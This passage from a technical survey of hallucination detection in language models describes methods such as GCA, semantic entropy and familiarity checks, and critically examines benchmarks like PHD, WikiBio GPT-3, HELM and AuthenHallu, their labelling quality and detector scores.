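GCA, the graph-based detector by Fang and colleagues, checks a passage one fact at a time. It represents each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Mary Holt, taught at, Bristol). GPT-4 extracts the triples, then compares them with the text to correct any mistakes.

The first half of GCA is a consistency check against ten more answers to the same prompt. Each answer becomes a graph in which the subjects and objects are nodes and the relations are links. A neural network mixes information from neighbouring nodes into each node, so the representation of "Bristol" depends partly on the other facts around it. For each triple in the passage, the program then looks through every sample:

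- If the sample has a triple with the same subject, a similar relation and a similar object, the score goes up by 1.
- If a similar object appears in a triple that doesn't match in subject and relation, such as (Mary Holt, studied at, Bristol), the score goes down by 1.
- Otherwise, the score stays the same.

A true fact that the samples happen to leave out gets no points, so the second half of GCA tests every triple directly. Because a question about a single fact can have many right answers, Fang and colleagues use three tasks that each narrow the possibilities in a different way:

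| Task | Example | What narrows the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the subject | Who taught at Bristol, was born in Leeds and wrote *Colour and Carbon*? | Other facts from the passage serve as extra conditions |
| Recover the relation | (Mary Holt, ?, Bristol) | Two given things can be related in only so many ways |
| Pick the true triple | Holt taught at Bristol, York, Exeter, Leeds, Hull or Durham | The model chooses from a list |

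The extra conditions in the subject task are triples that a test based on SelfCheckGPT rated as probably true. For objects, extra conditions would help less, because a passage usually has a few main subjects but many different objects. GCA uses a list there instead, and GPT-4 fills it with five alternatives of the same type. The model repeats each task several times, and the score for a task is the share of attempts that return the original. The final score for a triple is a weighted sum,

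*F* = *w*₁*S*ₕ + *w*₂*S*ᵣ + *w*₃*S*ₜ + *w*₄*C*

where the three *S* terms are the scores for the subject, relation and list tasks, and *C* is the score from the consistency check.

Narrowing the answers reduces false alarms, but it can also hide errors. Suppose the passage says Holt was born in 1931 and the true year is 1928. In the subject task, the extra conditions may be enough to identify Holt even though the year is wrong. In the relation task, "was born in" is the obvious link between a person and 1931. Only the list task gives the model a good chance to reject the date, and the list may not include 1928.

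Fang and colleagues removed parts of GCA to see how much each one contributed on PHD:

| Version | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.4 | 68.3 |
| Without the consistency check | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| Without the relation task | 52.1 | 65.6 |
| Without the list task | 52.1 | 66.3 |
| Without the subject task | 36.4 | 54.6 |
| Without any of the three tasks | 38.1 | 40.3 |

The reverse tasks matter more than the graph comparison, which adds only 1.4 points of F1. Removing the subject task alone lowered F1 more than removing all three tasks, so the other two seem to be useful only alongside it.

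The reverse tasks mainly stop GCA from flagging true passages. F1 and accuracy together imply that, without the tasks, GCA caught about 55 of PHD's 78 hallucinated passages and wrongly flagged about 156 of the other 222. With them, it caught about 59 and wrongly flagged about 76. This fits the tasks' purpose of keeping true facts from being rejected when the samples leave them out.

These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose each dataset's threshold using the same passages they tested on. On WikiBio, F1 was 90.7 with or without the reverse tasks. About 95% of WikiBio passages contain a hallucination, so flagging every passage would give an F1 of 97.

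### Recovering the answer to a question about one claim

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) combines a reverse step with a consistency check. A model turns each claim into questions, and the model that made the claim answers them without seeing it. If the answers differ in meaning, the claim is probably invented.

Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over different outcomes. Calculating it over exact wordings would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers. Semantic entropy first groups answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model or an NLI model decides. If *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that an answer to question *x* falls in group *c*, then

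SE(*x*) = −Σ_c *P*(*c* | *x*) log *P*(*c* | *x*)

When token probabilities aren't available, *P*(*c* | *x*) is just the share of sampled answers in the group. This version is black-box.

For a passage of several sentences, the procedure is:

1. A model splits the passage into claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
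4. A program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, and calculates the entropy.
5. The average entropy over the six questions is the claim's score.

A specific question keeps the model's answers on the same subject. Asking the model to rewrite each sentence would be simpler, but one rewrite might be about a person's family and the next about their profession, and such differences don't show that the model is uncertain about either.

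Here is how two questions might work for the invented claim that Mary Holt was born in 1931:

| Question | New answers | Groups, including the claim | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year was Holt born? | 1931; 1928; 1934 | {claim, 1931}, {1928}, {1934} | 1.04 |
| In which decade was Holt born? | the 1930s; the thirties; the 1920s | {claim, the 1930s, the thirties}, {the 1920s} | 0.56 |

The groups in the first row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 ln 0.25), or 1.04. Entropy can range from 0, when all four agree, to ln 4, or 1.39, when all four differ. The claim's score over these two questions is 0.80.

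The second row depends on a looser grouping rule, which Farquhar and colleagues used for passages. It groups two answers if at least one implies the other and they don't contradict each other. For example, "born in 1931" implies "born in the 1930s" but not the reverse, so the looser rule would group them together and the strict rule would put them in separate groups.

On single-sentence answers from six open models to trivia, science and arithmetic questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They checked the 150 claims by hand and found that 45 were false. Semantic entropy identified the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher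 AUROC than a method that showed GPT-4 the new answers before asking for a verdict. That method was slightly ahead after the most suspicious 20% of claims were removed, but such a small lead doesn't mean much with only 21 biographies.

Most of the errors came from the question writing, because the questions didn't always address the main point of the claim. Grouping can also fail. When Llama-2 70B gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the strict rule treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm. The prompt for new answers also includes the passage up to the claim, so an earlier mistake can carry over into the new answers, as in Mündler and colleagues' method. Semantic entropy isn't meant to catch errors that the model makes consistently.

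One advantage over reverse validation is that the model recalls facts in the usual direction. "In what year was Holt born?" goes from the name to the detail, so the reversal curse matters less. The reverse step only produces a question, which doesn't require recalling anything about Holt.

Newer experiments had less encouraging results for questions built from very small claims. When Bouchard and colleagues tested this on biographies, the best question-based method had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65, while comparing claims directly with ten other answers reached 0.72 to 0.79. Even asking for the model's confidence in each claim worked better than the questions. One difficulty is that a question can have more than one right answer. Katherine Ryan, for example, has several professions, but narrowing the question to "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. The original procedure might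 have done better, since Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and six questions per claim instead of one.

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, measure entropy in reverse, over the questions that could have led to an answer. Their method rewords a question in several ways, collects answers to each version, and measures the similarity among the questions and among the answers. From these similarities, it estimates the probability of each question given an answer, without needing a model to reconstruct anything. High entropy means that similar questions led to different answers, or different questions led to similar ones, and the method treats this as a sign of uncertainty. Song and colleagues report better results than semantic entropy on short questions, but they didn't test passages.

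### Checking familiarity before answering

Reverse checking can also happen before a model writes an answer. *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (Luo, Xiao and Ma, 2023) describes a system that checks whether a model is familiar with the things a question mentions. If it isn't, the system withholds the answer or looks for information first.

One method extracts the specialised names and terms from the question and has the model explain each one in a short paragraph. A program removes the term from the explanation, and the model then has to identify the term from the remaining text. For example, a model with little information about the drug Beyfortus will write a vague or invented explanation, and it is unlikely to recover the name "Beyfortus" from that.

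The program searches for likely replies that contain the right name and uses the probability of the best one as the score, rather than checking whether the model writes the name. This avoids the matching problem in reverse validation, since "Pepsi" can still have a high probability even if the model is more likely to write "Coca-Cola's biggest competitor". But the method is grey-box, and it needs control over how the model generates text, which most commercial interfaces don't offer. If a question contains several terms, the final score is an average that gives more weight to rarer terms.

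Luo and colleagues tested this with 515 questions about 180 concepts in fields such as medicine, law and music. They invented 74 of the concepts, so no model could be familiar with those. The method's AUROC was between 0.918 and 0.927 on four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The best competing method reached 0.872 on Vicuna 13B but no more than 0.74 on the other three. Directly asking the models whether they recognised a concept scored between 0.51 and 0.81.

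These scores aren't comparable with the others in this section, because the labels record whether a model is familiar with a concept, not whether its answer is true. For the real concepts, GPT-4 assigned the labels by comparing the model's explanation with a reference. When people rated Vicuna's explanations instead, the AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.892, still above the next-best method's 0.847. Familiarity with a subject doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can explain who someone is and still get their date of birth wrong.

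### Calls, units and finding the error

The table compares the designs for a passage with 25 claims. It leaves out calls that only compare texts, which a small NLI model can often handle.

| Method | What the model recovers | Unit judged | Model calls | Can it locate an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse validation | The subject's name | Passage | 2 | No, though the list variant may give a hint |
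| InterrogateLLM | The question | Whole answer | 5, or 15 with three models | No |
| GCA | Parts of a triple | Triple, then passage | More than 150 | Yes, to a triple |
| Semantic entropy | Answers to questions about a claim | Claim | About 500 | Yes, to a claim |
| Familiarity check | The name of a concept | Question, before any answer exists | 2 per concept | No, but it shows which concept is unfamiliar |

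Semantic entropy takes two calls per claim to write six questions and 18 calls to answer them. *SeSE* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, also mentions the amount of computation and the extra assumptions as drawbacks. GCA's three tasks take at least five calls per triple, even without repetition, and writing and splitting the samples adds about 30 calls.

The methods that can locate an error need roughly a hundred times as many calls as reverse validation. Much of the difference comes from asking new questions about every claim. The direct comparison in Bouchard and colleagues' study also scores each claim, but it needs only 11 calls, compared with about 175 for the question-based version.

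## How do people label passages, and what do the benchmarks measure?

A detector's score measures how well its output matches a set of labels, so it depends on who assigned the labels, what they counted as an error and which texts they read. Most tests of passage-level self-checking use PHD, the benchmark published with reverse validation, or WikiBio GPT-3, the one published with SelfCheckGPT. Most passages in PHD are accurate and each has a single label, while most in WikiBio GPT-3 contain errors and are labeled sentence by sentence.

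### How PHD was built

ChatGPT made few errors on common subjects. Other researchers had got around this by telling a model to make things up, but Yang and colleagues wanted errors that ChatGPT made naturally, so they looked for subjects it probably had little information about. They took entities from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 20 August 2021 and sorted them into three groups by number of Google results: under 100,000, from 100,000 to a million, and over a million. They drew 100 entities at random from each group and had ChatGPT write a short Wikipedia article about each one at temperature 0.

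Labelling a whole passage is slow, because someone has to find evidence for every claim in it. Ten candidates took a qualification test and three passed. These three then worked in two stages:

1. They compared each passage with the subject's Wikipedia article and labelled it factual, non-factual or unverifiable.
2. They searched the web for evidence on the unverifiable passages, using official websites from the first page of Google results, and relabelled each passage as factual or non-factual.

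A passage counts as factual only if evidence supports every claim in it. The workers also marked the words they thought were wrong or unverifiable, so researchers can use PHD to test detectors that locate errors.

To check quality, the researchers mixed in examples they had labelled themselves. The workers' agreement with those labels had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.848, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77. The Cohen's kappa shows that the workers applied the rules much as the researchers intended, but Fleiss' kappa is a better guide to whether another group of workers would produce the same labels.

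The workers found 14 non-factual passages among the 100 on the best-known subjects, 24 in the middle group and 40 in the least-known group. The overall share of 26% depends partly on the groups' relative sizes.

### Search results as a stand-in for training data

Yang and colleagues would have preferred to count how often each subject appears in ChatGPT's training data, but OpenAI hasn't released that data. They counted search results instead, because much of the training text came from the web. Passages failed more often as the counts fell. With 100 passages per group, the difference between 14 and 40 failures is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 14 and 24 could be chance (a 95% interval runs from about −1 to 21 percentage points).

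A search count is also a rough measure, because it counts pages that match a name and several things can share a name. One of PHD's subjects is the band Lacrimosa, but a search for its name also finds pages about a movement of Mozart's *Requiem*. The count also includes pages written after ChatGPT's training ended.

A more serious problem is that the number of search results affects the labelling as well as the model. If a subject has little coverage online, ChatGPT probably saw little about it, but the workers also had less evidence to check the passage against. A true claim that they couldn't confirm still caused the passage to be labelled non-factual, so some of the 40 passages in the least-known group may be accurate but poorly documented. Publishing the number of passages labelled non-factual only because of unverifiable claims would show how much this matters.

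### WikiBio GPT-3: sentences in three grades

Manakul and colleagues started from WikiBio, a dataset of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia biographies. They sampled 238 people from the fifth of its test set with the longest paragraphs, to avoid very obscure subjects. GPT-3 then wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each person, which produced 1,908 sentences. Annotators put every sentence in one of three grades:

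- **Accurate** (0): the information is correct.
- **Minor inaccurate** (0.5): some of the information is false, but the sentence is related to the subject.
- **Major inaccurate** (1): the sentence is entirely made up and unrelated to the subject.

The distinction between the two lower grades depends on relevance as well as truth. A sentence about the right person that gives the wrong birthplace is only a minor inaccuracy, however much the birthplace matters to the reader.

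Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, and one annotator labelled each of the other 1,707. When the two disagreed, the researchers kept the worse label. Cohen's kappa was 0.595 for the three grades and 0.748 when the two inaccurate grades were merged. If those 201 sentences had the same mix of labels as the rest, the annotators agreed on about 73% of them with three grades and 90% with two.

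Manakul and colleagues averaged the sentence grades to rank passages, but did not give each passage a yes-or-no label. Yang and colleagues needed such a label, so they derived it from the sentence labels. Fang and colleagues counted only 12 of the 238 passages as accurate throughout, so about 95% fail the strict rule that every sentence must be accurate.

A dataset like that can show whether a detector catches bad passages, but not much about false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 3 of the 12 accurate passages. Its false-alarm rate is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 57%, so the detector could be excellent or useless as a filter. None of the 200 passages that Yang and colleagues tested on are factual. The sentence labels don't have this problem, because 516 sentences are accurate.

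The number 12 depends on how many people labelled the sentences. If a second annotator disputed one sentence in ten, and the disputes fell at random, 57% of accurate eight-sentence passages would contain at least one disputed sentence. Keeping the worse label for each disputed sentence would then fail all of those passages.

### HELM: six models and shorter passages

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced HELM in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*. They had six open models with 6 to 40 billion parameters continue text from prompts based on Wikipedia articles. Annotators split each continuation into sentences and checked them against Wikipedia, then against Google if Wikipedia didn't cover the point. They ignored grammar and opinions, and they weren't allowed to use ChatGPT or similar tools. HELM labels both sentences and passages, and a passage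 is labeled as hallucinated if it contains at least one hallucinated sentence.

HELM contains about 1,200 passages, far more than PHD, but they average fewer than three sentences. Short texts pass the strict rule more easily, so results on HELM may not carry over to long answers. The exact number of sentences is unclear because the paper gives 3,342 in the text, but its table lists a total of 3,582 and has rows that add up to 3,437.

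Two people annotated every item, and Su and colleagues kept only the items on which both annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier, because the sentences that people disagree about are likely to be hard for a detector too. Those sentences tend to be vague or partly right.

Unexpectedly, only about 30% of the sentences by GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, contained a hallucination, compared with 55% for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. This may be because Llama 2 wrote more specific sentences, which give annotators more to mark wrong. A model's error rate on a benchmark depends on what it writes about as well as on how much it has learned.

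### Real conversations

Researchers wrote the prompts in all three datasets. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, instead built AuthenHallu from real conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, removed unsafe ones, and grouped the rest by topic. They excluded groups that were mostly stories or code, because it's hard to say objectively whether such text is right. From each remaining group they took the conversations closest to its centre, 400 in total, so unusual questions are underrepresented.

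Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%). That rate isn't comparable with PHD's 26%, because Ren and colleagues use a broader definition that includes conflicts with the user's question or the earlier conversation. In one example, a user asked how to make amphetamine and the model described what amphetamine is. The annotators labelled the answer a hallucination because it didn't address the question, although they found no false statement in it. Only 157 answers (19.6%) conflicted with facts.

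The error rate was 60% both for questions about mathematics and numbers and for questions about dates and times. A detector tested only on encyclopedia articles has been tested very little on either kind. These rates are for 2023 models, however, and newer models are much better at mathematics.

Ren and colleagues also tested six open models as judges. Each model saw a question and its answer and had to decide whether the answer contained a hallucination:

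| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 63.3 | 64.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.9 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.9 | 49.8 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9 | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0 | 27.9 | 38.5 |
| Flagging every answer | 31.4 | 100.0 | 47.8 |

Four of the six models did barely better than flagging every answer, or did worse. A majority vote among several models didn't beat the best single model on F1, which suggests that the models tend to make the same mistakes. Showing the judge the earlier part of the conversation raised Qwen 3's F1 slightly, to 64.3, but lowered it for the other five.

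The best F1 of 63.9 is less poor than it looks, because a judge can't be expected to match the labels much better than a second person would. When Ren and colleagues scored the annotators against each other in the same way, the average F1 was 73.8. The test included no frontier model, so it doesn't show how well the best judges of 2026 would do.

### How much agreement is enough?

| | PHD | WikiBio GPT-3 | HELM | AuthenHallu |
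|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text written by | ChatGPT | GPT-3 | Six open models | 25 models |
| Number of texts | 300 | 238 | About 1,200 | 800 |
| Human labels on | Passages | Sentences | Sentences and passages | Answers |
| Share with a hallucination | 26% of passages | 73% of sentences, 95% of passages | About 43% of sentences | 31% of answers |
| Agreement | Fleiss' kappa 0.77 | Cohen's kappa 0.748 (two grades) | Disagreements removed | Fleiss' kappa 0.591 |

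The kappas in the last row can't be used to rank the datasets, because kappa depends on the base rate as well as on the annotators' skill. Two annotators who agree on 90% of texts get a kappa of 0.80 if each marks half of the texts as hallucinated, but only 0.44 if each marks a tenth of them. The tasks also differ in difficulty. AuthenHallu's annotators judged answers on almost any topic, while the other datasets consist of encyclopedia-style text.

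Agreement figures may also cover only part of a dataset. In AuthenHallu, three people labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. One person labelled the other 200 alone. The kappa of 0.591 comes from the first 200, and it suggests that the labels on the other 200 may be unreliable.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had eighteen trained annotators compare answers with source texts, some of them very long. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so they collected up to six labels per sentence and took the majority. Their task was judging faithfulness to a given text, which is hard when the text is long, so the 77% doesn't transfer directly to WikiBio GPT-3. But most sentences in that dataset have only one label, so we can't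 tell whether a majority of annotators would have chosen the same one.

People disagree even more about where an error is. Belikova and Rykov studied Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which several annotators marked the hallucinated words in the same answers. They treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and scored them against the majority of the others. F1 was 0.65 when they counted shared characters and 0.29 when the marked stretches had to match exactly. In "born in Leeds in 1931", for instance, one person might mark only the year and another the whole phrase. One practical argument for passage-level labels is that they avoid this disagreement.

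### Natural errors and errors made to order

Belikova and Rykov argue that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. They compare benchmarks by the unit that people label, how the errors got into the text, and which types of error the labels distinguish.

Detectors can score much higher on errors a model was told to make than on natural ones. HaluEval is a popular benchmark whose false answers come from a model told to write plausible falsehoods. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to detect hallucinations on several datasets. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's question-answering set, but only 0.671 and 0.663 on two datasets with natural errors. The detector apparently learned to recognise the style of invented answers. The labels can also be wrong, because a model told to hallucinate may write something true, and the supposedly correct answers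 may contain natural errors.

PHD avoids most of this because ChatGPT's articles were meant to be accurate. But its subjects aren't a sample of what people ask about. Belikova and Rykov call benchmarks "semi-natural" when their makers choose conditions that cause more errors, and PHD seems to fit because it uses obscure subjects. A detector that learned to flag obscure subjects would do fairly well on PHD without finding any particular error.

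PHD and WikiBio GPT-3 both sort errors into broad categories. PHD gives the same label to a wrong date, an invented prize and a claim that nobody can check. A detector's overall score won't show whether it catches invented prizes but misses wrong dates, so someone has to read the passages to find out.

Chen and colleagues list seven things a good benchmark should have: natural errors, human labels for testing, long source texts, training labels with realistic mistakes, errors of faithfulness to a source, text from several models, and several subject areas. By their count, PHD has natural errors, human labels and several subject areas, while WikiBio GPT-3 has only the first two. For zero-resource detection, PHD's lack of long sources and faithfulness errors matters less than its lack of text from several models. All of its passages come from one version of ChatGPT, so a method could work well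 on that model's text and fail on another's.

### Labels from programs

Human labels are expensive, so many studies have a program compare each answer with a short reference answer. They often use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", one of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and the ROUGE-L F1 is 0.29. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.3, so the program labels the correct answer a hallucination.

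*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with those of three human annotators on 200 short answers by Mistral 7B. ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini each caught 96% of the answers people had marked wrong. But only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary data.

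Bad labels can make a detector look much better than it is. On one set of questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 when ROUGE-L supplied the labels and 0.584 when GPT-4o mini did. (The paper reports a drop of 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.) Answer length is part of the reason. ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores whether or not they're true, so a detector that responds to length will agree with its labels. Length also has some value as a signal. With GPT-4o mini's labels, the average length of several answers had an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral's text, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. Passage benchmarks also need to compare detectors with length, since length affects strict labels too.

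Using a strong language model as the labeller doesn't guarantee good labels either. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 short answers from three open models. Two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.808 on the 300 answers they both labelled. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 two different definitions of a hallucination:

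| GPT-5.4's agreement with people (kappa) | Llama 3 8B's answers | Gemma 2 9B's answers | Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim the reference doesn't support | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Only contradictions and false details | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

With the first definition, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that people had judged factual. Those answers often added true details that a short reference didn't contain. Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of about 0.7 even with the first definition, so a lack of ability doesn't fully explain the problem. The two models seem to have interpreted the instruction differently.

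Labelling rules also conflict on answers that contain no claim. Valjakka and colleagues don't count "I am not sure" as a hallucination, but Janiak and colleagues count refusals as wrong answers. A model that declines to guess would therefore look unreliable only in the second study.

When a language model supplies both the labels and the verdicts, the detector's score may measure how well the model agrees with itself. Chen and colleagues had a model label their test set, and only 75% of its labels were correct. A judge given a few worked examples scored an F1 of 0.929 against those labels, but 0.692 against human ones. Randomly flipping 15% of the human labels had the opposite effect, lowering the same judge's F1 from 0.692 to 0.613.

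### What goes out of date

A benchmark's text stays the same while models change. Newer models rarely write passages as bad as GPT-3's, so a high score on WikiBio GPT-3 is weak evidence that a detector will find a single false detail in otherwise accurate text. An old model may also become unavailable, so researchers can't draw new samples from it for a consistency check. White-box detectors have a similar problem, which Su and colleagues reduced by storing the models' internal activations along with the text.

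WikiBio was published in 2016, so it can't confirm true statements about what a person did later. PHD's Wikipedia copy is from August 2021, and anyone can still consult it. But the workers used live web pages in 2023 to label the unverifiable passages, and those pages may since have changed or disappeared.

Some facts change between the model's training and the labelling. ChatGPT gave a number of National Hockey League teams that was correct until another team joined in 2021, and a number of Lacrimosa albums that was correct until the band released a new one that year. PHD counts both passages as non-factual, although ChatGPT had made nothing up.

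Facts can also change after a passage is labelled. Suppose an annotator in 2023 approved a passage that gave the number of albums a band had released, and the band has since released another. A checker trained on newer data may flag the passage, which would be correct today, but the benchmark would count it as a false alarm. Belikova and Rykov define factuality by comparing a statement with what was known at a stated time. To apply this definition, a benchmark must store a date with every label and give the checker that date.

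## How well do these detectors agree with human labels?

In 2023, Yang and colleagues ran five detectors on the 300 PHD passages. Human annotators had labelled 78 of these passages non-factual. All five detectors used ChatGPT, which had also written the passages. The table gives the published precision, recall and F1 in percent. The last four columns are calculated from those rates and the number of passages in each class.

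| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Caught, of 78 | Wrongly flagged, of 222 | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse validation, list variant (entity matching) | 48.0 | 76.9 | 59.1 | 60 | 65 | 72.3% | 0.40 |
| Reverse validation, question variant | 40.7 | 73.1 | 52.3 | 57 | 83 | 65.3% | 0.28 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 26.0 | 97.4 | 41.1 | 76 | 216 | 27.3% | 0.00 |
| Cross-examination (LM vs LM), revised | 75.0 | 15.4 | 25.5 | 12 | 4 | 76.7% | 0.18 |
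| Direct judging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74.0% | 0.00 |
| Flagging everything | 26.0 | 100 | 41.3 | 78 | 222 | 26.0% | 0.00 |

The best detector agreed with the human labels only moderately, with a kappa of 0.40. The annotators agreed with each other more, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77. The two kappas are slightly different measures, but that can't explain such a large gap.

The list variant's accuracy is slightly below the 74% that comes from calling every passage factual. It does better than the question variant mostly because it raised 18 fewer false alarms, since it caught only three more bad passages. With 78 bad passages, the 95% interval for its recall is about 66% to 85%, so the difference in recall could easily be due to chance.

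### Which score matters for which use

F1 weights misses and false alarms equally and doesn't count sound passages that a detector correctly passes. Direct judging therefore has an F1 of 0 even though 74% of its verdicts are right, and flagging every passage gives a higher F1 than cross-examination. The order is reversed for accuracy, where cross-examination ranks first even though it misses 66 of the 78 bad passages.

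A filter that decides when to retrieve evidence can be judged by how many passages it flags and how many errors it misses. The list variant would send 125 of the 300 passages to retrieval. Of the other 175, 18 are bad, which lowers the error rate among passages that skip retrieval to 10%, from 26% without the filter. Cross-examination would send only 16 passages to retrieval, but 23% of the rest would be bad.

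Precision matters more for a warning shown to readers. Over half of the list variant's warnings would be wrong. Of cross-examination's 16 flags, 12 were correct, but with so few flags its true precision could be anywhere from about 48% to 93%.

One way to choose is to put a price on each kind of mistake. If a miss costs *c* times as much as a false alarm, the total cost on PHD is 18*c* + 65 for the list variant, 66*c* + 4 for cross-examination, 78*c* for passing everything and 222 for flagging everything. The cheapest option then depends on *c*:

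| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cheapest option on PHD |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Pass everything |
| 0.3 to 1.3 | Cross-examination |
| 1.3 to 8.7 | Reverse validation, list variant |
| Above 8.7 | Flag everything |

In medicine, for example, missing a hallucination could easily be more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary search. Retrieving evidence for every passage would then be better.

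These limits also depend on how common errors are in PHD, where 26% of passages contain one. If only 5% of passages contained an error and the list variant kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, about 12% of its flags would be correct.

### Familiar and obscure subjects

The list variant did very differently on PHD's three groups of subjects:

| Subjects | Caught | Wrongly flagged | F1 | F1 of flagging everything | Balanced accuracy |
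|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least known | 34 of 40 | 33 of 60 | 63.6 | 57.1 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 17 of 24 | 12 of 76 | 64.2 | 38.7 | 0.78 |
| Best known | 9 of 14 | 20 of 86 | 41.9 | 24.6 | 0.71 |

By balanced accuracy, reverse validation does worst on the least-known subjects. It catches most of the bad passages in that group, but it also flags more than half of the sound ones. Yang and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that the method struggles most with the best-known subjects, but F1 is lower there partly because that group has few bad passages, which doesn't affect balanced accuracy. The figures for the best-known group are also very uncertain, since catching 9 of 14 bad passages is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 35% to 87%.

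Flagging all 100 passages in the least-known group without reading them would catch 40 bad passages and wrongly flag 60 good ones, for an F1 of 44.9. That is higher than the F1 of either SelfCheckGPT or cross-examination. The list variant also separates good passages from bad ones within each group, especially the middle one, so it must be doing more than picking out the least-known group.

### GPT-3's passages

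On the 200 non-factual WikiBio passages by GPT-3, the question variant caught 74.2%, the list variant 67.2%, cross-examination 29.8% and direct judging none.

The question variant does better on this second test, while the list variant did better on PHD, probably because the question variant flags more readily. It also flagged more passages on PHD (140 against 125), and all of the extra flags were false alarms. The second test can't measure false alarms, so its results don't show which variant is better.

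### A checker that did not write the text

Yang and colleagues repeated the PHD test with Llama-2 7B, a smaller open model, in place of ChatGPT. The counts are again arithmetic from the published rates:

| Method, with Llama-2 7B | F1 | Caught, of 78 | Wrongly flagged, of 222 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse validation, question variant | 50.9 | 70 | 127 |
| Reverse validation, list variant | 50.0 | 70 | 132 |
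| Cross-examination, revised | 41.5 | 77 | 216 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 41.3 | 78 | 222 |
| Direct judging | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

The question variant flagged 197 passages instead of 140, and its false alarms rose from 83 to 127. Its F1 fell only from 52.3 to 50.9 because it also caught 13 more bad passages. The paper presents the small drop in F1 as a sign of robustness, but someone using the method as a filter would run about 40% more searches.

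Llama-2 has less information about these subjects, so it more often fails to name them, whether or not the passage is true. In the least-known group, the question variant flagged 91 of the 100 passages.

The number of flags from cross-examination changed even more, from 16 to 293. Llama-2's answers often contradicted what ChatGPT had written, and the examiner treated the contradictions as errors in the passage. SelfCheckGPT had the same problem with samples from Llama-2. In this setup, both methods measure the difference between the two models more than the truth of the passage. Reverse validation is less sensitive to this because it compares only a name, but it can still be affected.

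### Why SelfCheckGPT did so badly

SelfCheckGPT flagged 292 of the 300 PHD passages when ChatGPT did the checking, so it was no better than flagging everything. This is weak evidence about consistency checks in general, because the test used the BERTScore variant, which had the lowest passage-level correlation with human scores of the five variants in Manakul and colleagues' experiments. Its score barely changes when a date is changed, and PHD's stricter labels count such errors.

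The threshold was also a problem. Yang and colleagues tuned it on GPT-3's WikiBio passages and blame the difference between the two models' text, but a simpler explanation may be that the tuning data contained almost no factual passages. They say they optimised the threshold on "WikiBio-GPT3", which is their name for their subset of 200 non-factual passages. If they mean the subset, the best threshold is one that flags everything. Even on the full set, a threshold that flags nearly everything would score very well.

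Anyone using a scoring detector on a new model's text therefore needs some labelled passages from that model, both good and bad, in roughly the proportions they expect to see. Reverse validation avoids most of this work because a name either matches or doesn't. The list variant's 90% rule is also a threshold, but it is a fixed number.

### A later test with other thresholds

Fang and colleagues tested seven methods on PHD in 2024, including their own graph-based detector, GCA. For the methods that produce scores, they tried cut-offs from the average score up to three standard deviations above it and kept whichever gave the best results on that dataset. F1 and accuracy together determine the counts:

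| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Caught, of 78 | Wrongly flagged, of 222 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCA | 55.4 | 68.3% | 59 | 76 |
| Reverse validation, question variant | 52.3 | 65.3% | 57 | 83 |
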